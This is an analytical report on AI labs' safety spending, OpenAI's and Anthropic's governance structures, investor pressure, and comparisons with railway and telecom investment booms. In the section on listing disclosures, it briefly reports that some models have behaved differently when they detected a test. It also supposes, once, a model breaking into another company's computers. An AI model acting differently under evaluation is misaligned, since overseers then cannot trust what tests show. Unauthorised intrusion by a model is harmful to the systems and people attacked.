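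Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Within days the company closed their team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how well prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. The company called the change a routine reorganisation.

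In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its safety and alignment groups were working on subjects such as deceptive behaviour, monitoring models' reasoning and automating alignment research. Automating alignment research had been the main aim of the team OpenAI closed two years earlier, so by its own account that work continued in some form. Without staff numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now puts more or less effort into it.

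On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

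The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. The three researchers' salaries make no difference to OpenAI's safety budget, but if their former colleagues become afraid to speak frankly to evaluators, the company will get less safety for the same money. There is no public sign that investors were involved in the decision.

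### Share and amount

Suppose a lab spends 8% of a $10 billion budget, or $800 million, on safety. If its budget grows to $50 billion and safety's share falls to 4%, safety spending rises to $2 billion. That is two and a half times as much as before, but only 3% of the additional $40 billion went to safety.

Supporters of well-funded labs, who argue that money pays for safety, can point to the extra $1.2 billion. The dollar amount is the right measure for that argument because a large experiment costs the same whatever else the lab buys, and a method that works can protect every model the lab builds.

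For critics who think the money weakens safety, the relevant figure is safety's share of the budget. The rest of the budget, which mostly goes towards building more capable models and selling them, has grown from $9.2 billion to $48 billion. If that spending increases the danger faster than $2 billion of safety work can reduce it, the public is worse off even though labs are doing more safety work.

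If investors only follow the technology, both measures should respond to what models can do. A lab might spend more on safety after a model breaks into another company's computers, but a funding round without technical news should not change its priorities. Testing this would take several years of figures from the same lab, with the dates of its funding rounds and main technical advances.

A lab's total safety spending can rise without any increase in safety research, because some safety costs grow with the business. Suppose the total rises from $0.8 billion to $2 billion, and the original amount included $0.3 billion for monitoring customers' use of the models and $0.5 billion for research. If customer use grows fivefold and the unit cost of monitoring stays the same, monitoring now costs $1.5 billion. That leaves $0.5 billion for research, the same as before.

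Anthropic's safety spending has probably risen. At the July 2026 rate, safety might use $1.2 billion of compute a year. That would have been about 16% of the company's total compute bill in 2025, which was about $7.4 billion. Safety could have used that much in 2025, but it is unlikely. We don't know whether safety's share of compute has risen or fallen, because Anthropic has published it for only one week.

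In November 2026, Anthropic decided to move more than 100 people, about 2% of its staff, to safety work. The decision came soon after the listing, as we would expect if new money pays for safety, but moving existing staff costs little cash. It would be better evidence of that link if Anthropic kept those people in safety roles after releasing its next model.

### Money for safety outside the labs

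Labs also fund some outside safety research, though the amounts are tiny compared with what they spend on compute. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up to fund independent research. Google DeepMind's research fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, according to a listing that the Future of Life Institute cites. Anthropic pays for research fellowships and gives outside researchers credit to use its models, usually $1,000 each.

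The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has pledged far more, $25 billion, to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least the first $1 billion within a year. The money for resilience can go to independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but the foundation has not said how it will split the total between the two purposes. If only 3% of the first $1 billion went to safety research, that $30 million would exceed OpenAI's grant and the top of DeepMind's yearly range combined.

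Employees' wealth is another source of safety funding. Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which is more than it seems to spend on compute for safety research in a year. Nolan explains that many of its early employees came from effective altruism, a charitable movement whose members rank AI among the world's most neglected risks. Some of the money will probably reach AI safety groups, though donors can support other causes.

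This money also depends on investors. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion after the company's restructuring in October 2025. If investors lost faith in the labs, the shares that fund outside safety work would lose value and the labs' own budgets would shrink. Safety groups funded this way also have a reason to want a lab's share price to rise, which could make them less willing to criticise the lab.

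### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction like any other risk of death. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

In the model, people divide their income between consumption now and reducing a single risk that arrives at the end of a period. If s is the share of income they should spend on reducing the risk, then:

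s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here δ is the chance of extinction, L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for L, their product is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of their income to reduce the risk.

This is only a rough guide, because η and δ change as spending rises. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1% over ten years and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. Spending a share s of output each year then leaves a risk of:

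δ(s) = 0.5δ₀ + 0.5δ₀ × e^(−6.9s)

Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation, equal in size to today's population, raises the optimal share to 29.5%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The result is very sensitive to how effective the spending is. If it were only a fifth as effective as in the main example, the optimal amount would be zero.

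US output is about $30 trillion a year, so 1% is $300 billion and 8.1% is $2.4 trillion. Anthropic's safety compute, at perhaps $1.2 billion a year, is 0.004% of output. Ten labs spending that much would reach 0.04%. The pseudonymous forum writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used the model in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* to argue that spending was more than a thousand times too low. That now looks exaggerated if we count the labs' own work, since a thousandth of $300 billion is $300 million, less than the estimate for Anthropic alone. A gap of several hundred times is still plausible on Jones's assumptions.

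The field probably could not use $300 billion quickly, since that would be $500 million for each of the roughly 600 people McAleese counted. But Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of output, mostly by restricting normal activity rather than buying anything. Similarly, the cost of delaying a powerful model could count as safety spending, even though it would not appear in a safety budget.

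Labs have much less reason to spend on safety than society does. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $34 trillion. For shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of losing their whole investment is an expected loss of $15 billion, less than a two-thousandth as much. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

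## Whether trusts, charters and founder control hold investors off

A lab that followed its investors' wishes would probably spend much less on safety than society would want. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures that give someone other than investors a say in how much profit to sacrifice. But investors may keep their influence even if they lose their votes, because they can still refuse to put in more money.

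### The legal devices

| Device | How it restrains investors | Main weakness | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped profit | Investors keep returns only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in | New investors can refuse to pay unless the lab lifts the cap | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Nonprofit control | Directors whom investors cannot replace run the company or choose its board | Staff and money can leave | OpenAI |
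| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit | Directors decide how much weight to give it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Discovery Loop |
| Special voting shares | Founders keep most of the votes while owning a small part of the company | Founders may want the same things as investors | Anthropic |
| Trustee-appointed directors | People with no financial stake choose part of the board | Trustees do not run the company | Anthropic |

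In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. A cap this high matters only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, as it would if the self-improvement narrative proved true.

In the earlier release-or-test example, investors whose returns were capped at 150 of the 1,000 for first place would want the lab to test. But the other 850 would go to the nonprofit, whose directors might want to win because of the good they could do with the money.

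### The attempt to dismiss Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that investors could not replace these directors, who had no duty to protect investors' money. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the business but had no seat on the board.

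On 17 November the board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Two investors, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

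The investors could not outvote OpenAI's board, but Microsoft could hire the company's staff. It announced that Altman and some colleagues would join it, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Few buyers would have paid that for a company without its staff or its chief executive. Two days later the board gave in. Altman returned, all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft got an observer on the board.

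Investors clearly helped to defeat the nonprofit's directors, but it is hard to say how much the money mattered. The board never gave staff a full explanation, many employees were loyal to Altman, and personal conflicts may have contributed to his dismissal as much as safety concerns did. Employees might have threatened to leave even without a share sale.

Critics usually worry that directors like these will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter also worry that directors who answer to nobody will act rashly and achieve the opposite of what they want. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

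Fried and Reiter's other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 they decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving that company a permanent right to sell it there. After Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new parent company introduced a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the chair and two others ineligible. The directors challenged the limit in court. An owner that cannot outvote such directors may still try to change the rules they serve under.

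DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal status, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google never agreed, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

After Altman's return, investors used new funding to seek changes to OpenAI's structure. The company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not become a more conventional business within two years. In the $40 billion round of 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Fried and Reiter think SoftBank's condition was at least part of the reason for the restructuring.

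In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the profit cap and leave the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. It needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, whose law governs the nonprofit, and California, where the company mainly operates. After talking to them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

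| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on investors' returns | A fixed multiple of their investment | None |
| Control | The nonprofit's directors | The same nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company |
| Investors' power over directors | None | Two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
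| How directors weigh profit | They had no duty to pursue it | They balance it against the mission, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |
| Who can halt a release | The nonprofit's directors | The foundation's safety committee as well, even if the model passes the company's own thresholds |

Investors got the limit on their returns removed, but the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. The attorneys general could insist on that control because OpenAI needed their approval and they did not need investors' money. They also required directors to ignore profit on safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have only a general duty to balance profit against other interests.

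The new arrangement still relies on people supervising themselves. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was the safety committee's chair, whom the attorneys general require to stay off that board.

The foundation also owns 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be good evidence that the committee restrains the company only if the committee had overruled executives who wanted to launch the model.

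Investors may also try again. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms because the terms were making it hard to go public at a good price.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce the original mission, accusing Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of breaking a founding agreement. He dropped the case and filed a similar one that August. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the restructuring while the case continued. The case was still undecided in early May 2026, six months after the restructuring took effect. The attorneys general, unlike Musk, had got the terms of the deal changed before it closed.

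### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic chose its structure, whereas OpenAI inherited much of its structure from its years as a charity. In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman called the trust an innovative answer to the problem of governing AI, though they had advised Anthropic as its outside lawyers.

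Investors could bypass the trust through what Fried and Reiter describe as a "kill switch", which let a large enough majority of shareholders dismiss the trustees. A pseudonymous forum writer, loops (2026), found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

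Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out a different balance of power for the listed company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust holds another, Class T, which it uses to elect directors. Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains how the founders and the trust fill the seven board seats.

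| Decision | Who makes it | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| Three board seats | The trust | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Three other board seats | Shareholders, and so in practice the founders | The founders must agree among themselves |
| The seventh board seat | The trust nominates a director | A board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to the appointment or removal |
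| General shareholder votes | The founders | If they cannot agree, their votes follow those of public shareholders |
| Daily management and strategy | Executives, under the board | The trust can advise, or replace directors |

The trust therefore elects a majority of the board only if the founders accept its choice for the seventh seat. Before the listing, according to loops, the trust elected four of the seven directors, though one seat was vacant. It has formally lost sole control of the deciding seat, although an unpublished voting agreement may have limited its choice even before then.

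Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute it. The trust's share never expires, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

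Outside investors have little formal power under this arrangement. Public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. But Google can still tie its funding to Anthropic's revenue without a vote.

### Whether founder control makes a lab careful

Critics object that nothing in this structure obliges Anthropic to be cautious. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the company gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, so the trustees either accepted the change or failed to prevent it.

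Defenders reply that founder control removes the usual threat from the market. If an ordinary company gives up profit, its share price may fall until someone buys the company or persuades shareholders to replace the board. Gadinis (2026) describes the argument that Anthropic's directors could put the public first and comfortably withstand a falling share price. They also have a stronger legal position because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In July 2026 a Delaware court said that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while those of public benefit corporations must balance it against other interests. Twitter's directors could not weigh other interests in this way when Musk made a high offer for the company in 2022.

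Investors don't seem to ask for much in return for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with such shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, but this may be because successful founders find it easier to demand extra votes.

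Founder control protects whatever the founders want to do, whether or not it is cautious. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta and kept spending billions of dollars on virtual reality in 2022, when the company's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. But Meta also cut 11,000 jobs within weeks of an investor's public letter asking for savings. A founder with a majority can evidently protect a favourite project and still respond to the share price elsewhere. Whether safety gets that protection at Anthropic depends on how much its founders care about it.

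Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a one-third fall in the price would cost each founder more than $6 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, which reduces their personal interest but makes the charities they support dependent on the share price. Employees own shares too. The people who can overrule the trust therefore lose money when the price falls, while the trustees do not.

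### What a listing adds

A listed company has to report its finances every quarter, which gives investors a regular chance to ask why a model is late. In a survey of around 400 financial executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that about 80% would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Safety research is easy to cut in the same way. Anthropic's founders cannot lose a shareholder vote over a bad quarter, so they are freer than most executives to miss a target. But a lower share price would still make it harder to raise money and pay staff with new shares.

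Shares that staff can sell could harm safety or help it. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note arguing that employees with shares will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. On the other hand, employees who can sell on the market don't depend on a particular investor to buy their shares, whereas OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A researcher who has already sold enough to live on can also resign or complain more easily.

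Shai Bernstein compared US companies that went public with others that had planned to but withdrew, often because the stock market had fallen. The new patents of the companies that went public received about 40% fewer citations, a sign of less original work, and many of their skilled inventors left. If safety researchers behave like inventors, a lab that goes public could lose some of its best ones even if its safety budget grows.

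Listed companies must also disclose risks that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. If bad news about a model cut Anthropic's value at the offer price by 5%, shareholders would lose $75 billion and have a strong reason to check what the company had told them. Gadinis told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards. Anthropic made one such disclosure in November, when it told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

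But these rules concern investors' money, so a lab might not have to report a dangerous near miss that had no effect on its business. A lab also cannot report problems it has not noticed. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every use of its models, and that some models have behaved differently when they detected a test. He considers monitoring the weakest part of the company's system, because insiders at firms such as Enron and FTX knew about problems well before outsiders did.

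Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one person or group has more than half the votes. Anthropic qualifies, so its founders can control the committee that must approve the seventh director.

### What public benefit status enforces

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, even if its model harms the public. Shareholders suing a private company must together own at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, so the listing made it far easier for shareholders worried about safety to sue. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

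Shareholders might disagree about which decision serves the public. One goal in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "democracies hold the lead in AI". A director could defend a quick release as serving that goal, or a delay as serving the company's safety goals.

Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new company, is also a public benefit corporation. Dean describes its aim as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster", and his funding announcement does not mention safety. If the company's legal purpose is worded similarly, a director who wanted to release a self-improving system quickly could argue that the public purpose required it. Investors who also wanted speed would have no reason to sue.

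A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. In Delaware this now takes only the board's approval and an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation under Nevada law and had dropped the status by May 2024, but CNBC did not report the change until August 2025. Unlike OpenAI, a company like this does not need an attorney general to approve the change, and nobody outside may notice that the duty has gone.

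## What earlier technology booms overbuilt, who owned it afterwards, and how AI compares

Trusts and public benefit duties restrain investors only while a company can pay its bills. If a frontier lab went bankrupt, its creditors' claims would come first, and other companies would probably end up with its models and staff. Earlier technology booms show how this can happen. Companies often overbuilt, adding capacity well before there were enough customers to pay for it, even when the technology did most of what its promoters promised.

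### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. The best lines paid dividends of around 10% a year, while government bonds paid little more than 3%, and promoters told investors that new lines would do as well. Investors also had reason to hurry, because each railway needed Parliament's permission and the first company to win a route had a good chance of keeping competitors away. Promoters rushed to hand in plans for about 800 railways on 30 November 1845, the deadline for the next session of Parliament.

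Railway investors typically paid a deposit of a tenth of a share's face value and owed the rest in instalments as the company built its line. Someone with £100 could take on £1,000 of shares and owe another £900. Share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway from 1844 to 1847, but companies never built about a third of it.

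Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand for the railways. By 1850, railway companies had raised about £240 million, so a 10% return would have required yearly profits of £24 million. Their revenue that year was only about £13 million, out of which they had to pay for coal, wages and repairs.

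The investors who missed this included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Individuals like them supplied almost all the money. According to Odlyzko, railway construction at its peak in 1847 employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers.

Railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Building continued for years after the peak because shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. The London and North Western, the largest company, cut its dividend from 10% to about 5%. George Hudson, who controlled more than a quarter of the network, lost his position in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had paid dividends out of capital.

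The railway network had tripled to about 6,000 miles by 1850, and yearly passenger journeys had risen from about 25 million to about 70 million. But the railways were much less profitable than investors had expected.

Few working railways closed. Larger companies absorbed smaller ones, usually paying with their own shares or a guaranteed rent instead of cash. Shortly before the peak, the Midland Railway took over the lines between Birmingham and Bristol by promising 6% a year on their capital. In 1854 three northern companies, two of them from Hudson's group, merged into the North Eastern Railway, which had a near-monopoly in its region. The three companies' shareholders kept a stake, but it was worth far less than they had hoped.

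American railways, which relied more on borrowing, fared worse. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, says the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than 100 railways and led to a five-year depression. A British company could cut its dividend in a bad year, but an American one that missed an interest payment could lose its railway to its creditors.

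### Telecom networks from 1996 to 2002

In 1996 the US government opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies began building networks for the internet. They told investors that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The claim came mainly from the telecom company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998.

Traffic had doubled about every hundred days for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then researchers at AT&T, showed in 1998 that by 1997 it was doubling only about once a year. Doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, each year. Over five years, traffic would grow about 310,000-fold at that rate, but only 32-fold if it doubled yearly.

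Forecasts of AI progress also depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. The length of task that AI can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and about 33,000-fold at the recent one of four months. METR's measurements are much better evidence than WorldCom's claim, but they don't show how long the faster rate will last.

Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after 1996, most of it borrowed. Digging trenches is expensive and glass fibre is cheap, so they buried far more fibre than they needed. Engineers then learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied its capacity. By 2002, less than 5% of US long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates at the time, and the price of sending data on some busy routes had fallen by about 90%.

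Suppliers had made the boom bigger by lending to their customers. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised up to $8.1 billion in such loans by 2000, and its shares later lost more than 95% of their value. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* names Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks among the companies that went bankrupt. Their new owners paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost.

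| Company | Bankruptcy | Later buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSINet | 2001 | Cogent, for most of the US business (2002) | About $10 million |
| 360networks | 2001 | Zayo (2011) | $345 million |
| Global Crossing | 2002 | ST Telemedia of Singapore, for 61.5% (2003) | $250 million |
| WorldCom, renamed MCI | 2002 | Verizon (2006) | About $8.5 billion |

ST Telemedia paid a price that valued all of Global Crossing at about $407 million, less than 2% of the $22 billion of assets the company listed when it went bankrupt. A buyer that pays so little can charge customers much less and still make a profit. Croucher (2026) notes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up and the networks did not go to waste, although many of the companies that built them failed.

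### How often booms end in a bust

These two cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how common such endings are. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, summarise a much broader survey, in which Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries. He found about 200 booms that required physical building, such as those in British bicycle factories in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

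If the 200 booms were independent, sampling error alone would put the true rate of busts between about 69% and 81%. But a single financial panic can end several booms at once, so the survey contains less information than 200 independent booms would. The rate also depends on what counts as a boom, since historians more easily remember inventions that attracted many investors and then ruined them than inventions that grew steadily. The 58% describes only the busts, so the typical fall across all the booms would be smaller.

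Deutsche Bank studied fewer technologies, 19 in total, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. Its researchers dated the stages of each technology and analysed thousands of listed companies, using AI tools for work they said would have been unrealistic a year earlier. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), AI-related shares made up about 37% of the value of the 100 largest US companies in 2025 and still make up about 30%. Railways reached nearly 80% in the nineteenth century, when the stock market was much less varied. Every other technology in the study peaked almost 20 percentage points or more below AI.

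Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank* reports that shares in seven earlier computing technologies typically peaked relative to the rest of the market about 5.4 years after the technology's commercial start. Between the fifth and tenth years, they lost about half of what they had gained on the market. The study treats ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 as the start of commercial AI. If AI followed the same path, its shares would peak relative to the market in spring 2028.

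The researchers also tested five signs that a boom might be about to end. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, lists them.

| Warning sign | Present for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading shares in the technology have doubled in two years | Yes |
| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% in that time | Yes |
| US share prices are unusually high compared with ten years of profits, at more than 1.5 times the 20-year average of that ratio | Yes |
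| The biggest leading companies have pulled at least 25% ahead of the average one in two years | No |
| The number of leading companies on the stock market has doubled in three years | No |

In earlier booms with exactly three of these signs, shares fell by a median of 67% from their peak. But only a few of the 19 technologies can have had exactly three, and researchers who know how past booms ended can easily choose signs that fit them. The bank's analysts did not think a crash was imminent, as Werther (2026) also reports in *Achtung*. Past shake-outs usually needed an outside cause, such as a recession or a shortage of finance, and few AI companies had yet failed or merged.

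### Why a boom can end badly without foolish investors

A crash does not prove that investors were irrational. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) how shares in a successful new technology could rise and then fall even if everyone valued them correctly.

Their argument begins with uncertainty about how productive the technology will be. Suppose a company will make a profit of 1 next year, its profits will grow at a rate g, and investors want a yearly return of r. Its shares are then worth:

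V = 1 / (r − g)

If r is 10% and g is certain to be 5%, the company is worth 20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, it is worth either 12.5 or 50, so investors will pay the average, 31.25. Average growth is still 5%, but fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price falls by 36%, from 31.25 to 20.

Investors may also want a higher return as the technology spreads. While the technology is small, they can limit their risk by owning other companies. Once much of the economy depends on it, its failure would also hurt most of their other investments. If they now want a return of 12%, the company is worth only 14.3. Without anyone making a mistake, its value has fallen by 54% in total, close to the median in Gildea's busts.

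Pástor and Veronesi argue that we remember the technologies that spread. Early investors thought widespread adoption was unlikely, so good news raised prices before growing risk lowered them. In hindsight, the rise and fall in prices look like a bubble, but investors could not have predicted them.

This theory does not seem to explain the British railways. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 and tested whether investors wanted higher returns because widespread adoption of railways was becoming more likely. They found little evidence of this. The question is still open because there is also statistical evidence that dividends, growth and risk explained railway share prices throughout the period.

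The theory fits AI better in one respect. AI-related shares make up about 30% of the value of the largest US companies, so an ordinary pension fund can no longer treat AI as a small risk that its other investments will offset.

A race for a single prize can cause overbuilding too. Suppose five labs each spend 100 on compute for an equal chance of a prize worth 600. Each lab's average winnings are 120, more than it spends, so each is right to enter. Four of them will still lose everything they spent, and if customers need only one lab's capacity, four-fifths of what the labs built will be unneeded. The self-improvement narrative encourages this because investors who believe it expect one very large prize.

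### What a bust leaves behind

The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that booms and crashes serve a useful economic purpose. When a new technology appears, financiers pay for far more infrastructure than ordinary businesses would risk. After the crash, governments write new rules, control passes from financiers to companies that make and sell things, and people across the economy learn to use what the boom built. Railways spread across Britain in this way, and cheap fibre later helped make online video possible.

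The economist and venture capitalist William Janeway calls such episodes "productive bubbles". Janeway (2025) argues that the crash of 2000 did fairly little economic damage because speculators had mostly bought shares and overall borrowing was limited, even though telecom companies had borrowed heavily. This matters for AI because companies are financing more of the building with debt. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found most of the largest US cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in.

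A bigger difference is how long the infrastructure lasts. If demand takes five years to catch up with what companies have built, fibre that works for 25 years will have lost only a fifth of its life, but a chip that stays useful for five years will be worth almost nothing. *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) points out that idle AI chips lose value as quickly as smartphones do. Since chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, a long bust would waste most of the money. The buildings, power connections and published research would last, but the models, like the chips, go out of date within a few years.

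Even wasteful building can be better than the available alternatives. Odlyzko (2016) thinks a central plan for Britain's railways in the 1840s would probably have produced a less efficient network, because most experts shared the same mistaken ideas about demand.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI-related shares fell twice in the second half of 2026. On 28 July the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, closed 9.5% below its 2 June high, according to Huxiu's *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了* (2026). Prices then recovered, apart from some bad days such as 14 September, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 147 points after the heads of AI companies called for slower development (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*).

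The second fall was much larger. Newman (2026) reports in *Rick on CNN* that between 6 October and 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 12% and an index of chip companies fell by 38%. The Nasdaq Composite was 18% below its peak. In the last week alone it fell by 10%, its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and were back near the offer price of $83 a day later.

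Shares in companies that rent out computing capacity fell most. FX168 (2026), another Chinese financial news service, reports that by 17 November Oracle's shares had fallen by about 65% from their 2025 high, and CoreWeave's by more than 73%. Both companies had built data centres largely to serve AI labs, so investors may have been judging the labs' ability to pay.

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, compares the share price falls with those of 2000. The table shows how far each company's shares had fallen from the year's high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026.

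| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
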